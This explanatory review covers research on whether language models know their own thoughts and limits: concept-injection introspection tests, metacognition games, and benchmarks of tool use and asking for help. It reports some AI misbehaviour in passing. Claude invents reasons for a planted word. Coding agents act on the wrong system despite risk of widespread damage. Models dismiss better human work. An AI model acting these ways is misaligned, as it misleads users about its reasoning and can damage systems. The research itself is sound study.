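It is hard to check a model's reports about itself when nobody knows what the right report would be. Jack Lindsey, the first author of the Haiku study, got round this problem in 2025 by putting a known concept into a model's activations and asking whether it noticed anything. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) calls this a kind of "targeted digital neurosurgery". The method, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes, is known as concept injection:

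1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern for the concept of bread.
3. Start a new conversation, explain that someone may have inserted a thought into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add the pattern to the activations while the model reads the question and replies.

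The model has to report that it detects something before it names the concept. Otherwise the test would prove little, because a model strongly inclined to say "love" might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with that word. The reply would be correct, but the model would not have been aware of the concept before it said the word.

When a concept was inserted at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named it in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never claimed to detect anything. Opus 4 did about equally well, and the other Claude models did worse. Pretrained models not trained as assistants often claimed to detect thoughts that were not there, and overall did no better than chance.

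Inserting a pattern might make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. To test this, Lindsey inserted the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say "yes" more often. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only because this let it talk about the inserted concept, such as bread. When Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, the detection rate was still 18%.

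In another experiment, Lindsey made Claude answer an ordinary sentence with one unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. But if he had also inserted the concept of bread into its activations before the reply, Claude often said it had intended the word and invented a reason for it. Claude was apparently checking the word against a record of its earlier activity, and falsifying that record could mislead it.

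These results depend heavily on the setup. When Lindsey inserted a concept and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. Random patterns with no known meaning also led it to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials, though they had to be much stronger. So the model may partly be detecting that something has disturbed its activations, rather than which concept was inserted.

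### Shiller's review

A year of further experiments has not settled the question. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran existing versions of the test on a wide range of models and looked at how much he could explain without assuming that models introspect. He calls the current results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

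One complication he examined is that many assistants deny having mental states because of how they understand themselves as AI. Training a model to do this might make it answer "no" whatever it could detect, but without this training it might answer "yes" too easily. The same problem may appear in Lindsey's results, where some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals were more willing to take part, but several of them also reported thoughts when he had inserted none.

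Shiller leaves open whether some models can introspect. He could not directly test the models with the best results, because the companies that own them do not let outsiders insert anything into their activations. He argues that if open models produce similar results for ordinary reasons, researchers at those companies have to show that their own models are different. Lindsey's control questions are evidence of this kind for Claude, but only people with the same access can repeat them.

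Even a clear success would not show that models can report their own ignorance, because detecting the concept of bread is a different task from detecting that one does not know a birthday. Lindsey found that two of his experiments worked best at different layers, which suggests that they involve different mechanisms. Ferrando and colleagues ran a more relevant test, in which they changed a signal about knowledge in Gemma and asked the model about its knowledge. The Gemma models were small and date from 2024, so the result would need to be tested on current models.

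### The behavioural case for limited introspection

Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests models with two games instead of asking them about themselves. A model does better in these games if it can act on information about its own answers. The first, the Delegate Game, is the delegation test mentioned earlier. The model has seen how its teammate did on some previous questions, and the team tries to answer as many questions correctly as possible.

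A model could do well in the game by passing on questions that look hard for everyone, without assessing its own knowledge. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the length of the question and other visible signs of difficulty, and for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then measured how closely the remaining differences in a model's decisions matched whether it had answered each question correctly in an earlier test.

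Many of the 17 models still had a positive correlation, and newer ones generally did better. But the highest correlation was 0.3, so whether a model had answered correctly earlier explained at most 9% of the remaining variation in its decisions. Few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions.

This measure is strict because a model whose internal signal is a poor guide to the right answer scores badly even if it uses the signal well. Ackerman therefore also compared each model's decisions with how widely it had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test. On multiple-choice questions, this correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. A model cannot read these probabilities directly because it computes them at the end, but it may have access to an earlier signal that influences them. Ferrando and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues, found candidates for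 such a signal inside models.

The other game, Second Chance, tests whether a model can tell what it would have answered. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test without the answer it had given, told it that the answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid saying it. Since models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, he compared the results with a version in which he said only that the answer had been lost in transmission.

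Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the effect was modest. Some may have used strategies that did not require self-knowledge, though none of the alternatives Ackerman tested could explain the GPT models' results. Models that did well in this game did not always do well at delegating, so predicting one's own answer and judging whether it is right may be separate skills.

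These results are harder to dismiss as imitation of how people talk about the mind, since the models did not have to describe themselves. But they are still indirect, because a model may have learned which questions are hard for language models in particular, and Ackerman's controls would not remove all of that knowledge.

The Delegate Game may also underestimate some models, because researchers can't easily test whether a model knows which questions to delegate if it almost never delegates. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some hardly delegated at all, even to one that had got every question right. Ackerman suggests that this reluctance, perhaps a result of later training, explains GPT-5's weak result.

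## Whether systems in use ask for help when they should

A system gains little from recognising that it may fail unless it acts on that. Some models in Ackerman's game hardly ever passed a question to a better teammate. By contrast, many models use tools such as calculators and search engines even when they could answer without them.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, studied when six open models call tools. They wrote easy, medium and hard tasks that involved calculations, factual questions or step-by-step procedures, such as working out what a program will print. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. When told to use tools sparingly, models skipped calls they needed as well as unnecessary ones. For one small Qwen model, each skipped call reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

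The researchers then had each model attempt the tasks without tools to find out which ones it needed tools for, and trained a probe to predict this from the model's activations just before it replied. The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. When they used its prediction to write the opening words of the reply, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", the models made 38% fewer tool calls and lost only 1.7% in accuracy.

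Sun and colleagues conclude that the models know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. The probe may partly measure how hard a task looks, since the hard calculations had longer numbers and the hard factual questions were about invented things. The probe's AUROC was still at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, where these cues are weaker. The models had useful information that they did not use, but it may have been about the tasks rather than about themselves.

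### Asking needlessly and failing to ask

A system can ask for help with a task it would have managed alone, which wastes the helper's time, or it can carry on alone and fail. Two measures capture these errors:

Precision = needed requests for help / all requests for help

Recall = needed requests for help / all tasks the system would fail alone

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests agents that can question a simulated person, uses a similar pair of measures. It calculates the share of an agent's questions that are relevant (precision) and the share of the missing information that they cover (recall), then combines the two in an F1 score. An agent that asks fifty questions per task will have good recall but very low precision.

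An F1 score can still reward a system for asking more often, even if it is no better at judging when it needs help. Suppose systems A and B can each do 60 of 100 tasks alone, but only A can tell which ones. The last column below averages how often the system asks when it needs help and how often it doesn't ask when it doesn't need help.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average of the two shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
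| A, asking about the 40 it cannot do | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B, asking about everything | 40% | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| B, asking about a random half | 40% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| B, never asking | none | 0% | 0% | 50% |

B's F1 score rises as it asks more, but the average stays at 50% because B is never better than chance at judging when to ask. The average gives equal weight to the two errors, though one is often more serious than the other. How readily a system should ask depends on how much trouble asking causes and how serious a failure would be.

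Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found a way to calculate such an average from an existing test, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. In half of its 800 multi-turn tasks, one turn lacks something the model needs, such as a detail from the user or a tool. The test's designers say the model should then ask, but the scoring program skips that turn, so a good question gets no credit. The simulated user follows a fixed script and cannot answer questions, and a model that asks again on a later turn can fail the whole task.

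Each incomplete task is a copy of a complete one with a single piece removed, so Liu and Han compared what models did with the two versions in 223 matched pairs. A model should take the action, such as placing an order for shares, when the request is complete and hold back when it is incomplete. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Model | Acts when the request is complete | Holds back when something is missing | Average | Official score on the incomplete tasks |
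|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8% | 59.2% | 78.5% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% | 22.9% |

Six of the seven models had averages between 75.8% and 80.7%, with overlapping margins of error, so they were about equally good at judging when to act. They differed much more in how readily they acted. Qwen3.6-27B acted on almost every complete request, but also on 43.5% of the incomplete ones. It ranks first on the official score, and GPT-5.4 ranks sixth.

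When Liu and Han also added a line to the prompt telling GPT-5.4 not to ask, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, while its average in the paired test barely changed. Telling Gemma 4 31B to ask before guessing raised its average in that test by 4.5 points but did not raise its official score. A developer who tuned a model to this leaderboard would therefore teach it not to ask, much as tuning to accuracy tests teaches models not to abstain. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that agents that ask about equally often can differ considerably in how well they judge when to ask, so counting questions is not a good way to measure that judgment.

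In all these tasks, something is missing from the request or the list of tools. A model doesn't need to know anything about its own abilities to notice that an order is missing the company's name.

### Asking for a hint before and after trying

An earlier experiment came closer to testing self-knowledge, because the requests were complete but often too hard. In *I Need Help! Evaluating LLM's Ability to Ask for Users' Support*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024) had seven models turn questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. A model could get a hint written by a person, such as how to calculate a financial indicator from the columns in a table. Giving GPT-4o a hint for every question raised its accuracy from 31% to 51%.

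The researchers asked each model whether it needed a hint at one of three points: before writing the query, after writing it, or after seeing what the database returned. They plotted the improvement in accuracy from hints against the share of questions on which the model asked for one. The area under this curve is about 0.5 for a model that asks at random.

| Model | Before writing | After writing | After running the query |
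|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Four of the seven models did no better than chance until they saw the result of running their code. Even then, Llama 3 was at chance and another model was barely above it. An error message or an empty table is an obvious sign of trouble, so the improvement after running the code is not evidence of insight into the model's own knowledge. The finding is still useful to designers, because letting a system try something and see the result can be an easier way to improve its requests for help than increasing its self-knowledge.

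The curve also depends on both asking for help at the right time and using that help. Once it had written its queries, GPT-3.5 could tell better than chance which were wrong, but it corrected relatively few of them with the hints it requested, so its overall result was close to random. These models are now old, and the prompt asked them directly whether they needed a hint, so the experiment does not show whether they would have asked unprompted.

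### Using tools and searching the web

A model with tools has more choices than answering or asking. For *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) wrote 3,652 questions that nobody could answer without a tool or outside data. Depending on the question, the model should call a tool, ask the user for a missing detail, or say that it cannot answer with the tools it has. They made these last questions difficult by keeping them close to what the tools could do. For example, a model with access to student records might have to recognise that the records do not include grades.

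On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right kind of response 64% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. Small models improved with training, but could become too reluctant to use tools. A model with 4 billion parameters fell from 58% to 52% accuracy on a separate test in which it should call a tool, after Ross and colleagues added their examples to its ordinary training. The drop was smaller when training also showed the model wrong responses to avoid, and a model twice as large had no drop.

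Newer small models still have this problem. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on When2Call and found overall accuracies of 55% to 70%. The models were good at calling tools when they should, but much worse at holding back when they shouldn't. The researchers identified features inside each model that favoured calling a tool and others that favoured asking the user for information. When both groups were equally active, the models still tended to call. Correcting this bias raised accuracy on questions that needed no call by 4 to 17 points in five of the six models, with little loss of accuracy on questions that did need one. Part of the failure therefore lay in how the models chose between actions. Results from small models are a poor guide to how the best current assistants behave.

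A different paper with the same main title, *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), includes a larger model and tests whether web searches help. Seven models described 500 people, places and other things taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model did this without searching, with a search every time, and with a free choice of whether to search. The table gives average factual accuracy scores, with the share of questions searched in brackets. The last column gives the score from choosing, in hindsight, the better of the first two results for each question.

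| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Chooses for itself | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the answers and gained nothing on average. It sometimes searched when it did not need to and sometimes failed to search when it did. Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither showed any judgement about when to search. The hindsight scores are an unfairly high standard, because a model's answers vary by chance and the scores always use the luckier one. But searching also did real harm, making GPT-OSS-120B's answer worse 32% of the time when the model already had a good answer without it.

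GPT-5.5 also sometimes searched for things it had said it did not need help with. A model's statement about whether it needs help therefore does not reliably predict whether it will seek help.

Wu, Lee and colleagues trained small programs to predict, from the open models' activations, whether a model needed a search and whether a search would help. The programs predicted need fairly well but struggled to predict benefit, which also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. This is a practical version of Socrates' difficulty in the *Charmides*, since even a system that knows its own limits may not know whether a particular helper can do better.

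### Asking a person what they meant

People often give instructions that leave more than one sensible action open. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The researchers' method, KnowNo, decides whether to ask in four steps:

1. A language model lists four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
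2. The model gives each option a probability of being the right one.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, the technique that Xu and colleagues used to decide when a model should answer. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example situations with known right actions and set the cut-off so that the right action would pass it in at least a chosen share of new situations, such as 85%. The robot is guaranteed to choose the right action at least that often only if new situations resemble the examples, the robot has correctly identified the objects around it, and the person answers correctly.

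In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it could not ask for help. It completed 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. But it asked for help in 67% of the tasks. With a simpler rule that used the model's probabilities without this calibration, it had to ask in 81% of the tasks to choose the right plan as often.

With GPT-3.5 in place of Google's PaLM 2, the method still chose the right plan 87% of the time in simulation, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. The guarantee does not require good self-knowledge, because a system with poor judgement can meet the target by asking more often, though better self-knowledge reduces interruptions.

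Requests for software projects leave out much more. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from real freelance jobs, each worth at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then had to write the software without further help. It passed a task only if the software passed every test.

| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | Given all requirements at the start |
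|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but the models still missed or misunderstood requirements. The best of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after questioning the client. Across the nine models, agents gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of the requirements that were missing at first but that the client later fully explained. The agents had been told to clarify important details, so these results don't show whether they would have asked on their own.

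*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested how five set-ups using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode handle vague instructions for running and maintaining software systems. When an instruction did not make clear which system it referred to, the agents often acted on the wrong one. Signs that an action could do widespread damage only weakly affected their behaviour. This is worrying because an agent should be quicker to ask when a mistake could do more damage, even if it is no less sure what the user meant.

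### Questions and interruptions in everyday work

Experiments can put a system in situations where it needs help, but they do not show how often it asks in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%.

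Anthropic takes the increase in Claude's questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some sense of when it is uncertain, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also involve more steps and choices, so an agent with the same small chance of asking at every step would ask more often on them even if it had no sense of its limits.

The reasons for stopping are more informative. Claude classified these itself, so the shares are approximate.

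| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To fill in technical background or correct Claude | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
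| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few of these stops clearly involve Claude recognising that it does not know something. It cannot get into a locked account however much it knows, and a choice between two good designs may depend only on what the user prefers. The 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections may include many cases where Claude should have asked but did not. The table omits mistakes that users did not notice.

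At least three things could produce the same pattern of questions. Claude may be able to detect its uncertainty. Anthropic also trains it to ask about ambiguous tasks, which could make it ask more often without improving its judgement. Finally, the design of Claude Code affects both Claude and the user, since its planning mode may prompt questions and its default settings require users to approve each action. Anthropic describes an agent's autonomy as the joint result of the model, the user and the product.

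Records of use cannot separate these causes, because they don't show what would have happened if Claude had carried on without asking. Liu and Han could judge each decision because they had the complete version of every incomplete request. A company could get closer to this by letting a copy of the agent continue in a safe environment whenever the original stops to ask. If it checked whether the copy failed, it could see whether the agent was asking at the right times. It could also run one model in two products, or two models in the same product, to see how much the questions depend on the product.

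Chatbots that answer questions from the public have fewer of these safeguards. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the replies to 22 questions on topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main false claims that the more sensitive questions were about.

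However, the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. Several also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which they could have avoided by asking where the user lived or explaining that the rules differ. Outdated information is harder for a chatbot to detect, as it was for N.N., who had not heard that Lincoln was dead. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies between answers, which a user who asks only once could not spot. With only 22 questions, the study is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often they make them.

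Asking for help also helps a model only if it accepts that someone else's work can be better than its own. Hong's November 2026 study for Epoch AI found that, in research tasks, recent models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A model with this bias could ask a colleague for advice at the right moment and then ignore it.

### What users think the model knows

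If a model does not ask for help, its user may still notice the problem and check the answer. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to work this way. They let it act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This works only if users can tell when something is wrong. A programmer can run the code, but someone who asks about a medical symptom can usually judge the answer only by its wording.

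To test how well people judge a model's accuracy from its wording, Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates were worse than the model's internal confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

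The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, expressing more doubt where that confidence was low. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling which answers were right. Some of the users' overconfidence therefore came from the model's usual wording, which left out useful information the model had about its own reliability.

This experiment measured what people believed, which may differ from what they would do. Someone can read "I'm not sure" and still follow the advice because checking it takes too long. People can also make the same two errors as models, by checking answers that were right and trusting answers that were wrong. A trial of what people do with the advice would let them look things up or consult an expert, either of which would take time. It would measure whether expressions of doubt led them to check wrong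 answers more often without also checking all the right ones.
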